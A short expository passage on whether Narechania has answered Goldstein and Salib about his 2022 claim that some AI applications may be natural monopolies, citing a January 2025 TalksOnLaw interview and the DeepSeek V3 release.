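Narechania does not appear to have published a reply to Goldstein and Salib. His most recent known comments on the subject are in the TalksOnLaw interview of 10 January 2025, about two weeks after DeepSeek released V3. TalksOnLaw's written summary does not mention DeepSeek. Narechania could accept much of the later evidence without abandoning his theory, because in 2022 he claimed only that some applications may be natural monopolies and acknowledged that new technology had ended such monopolies before.
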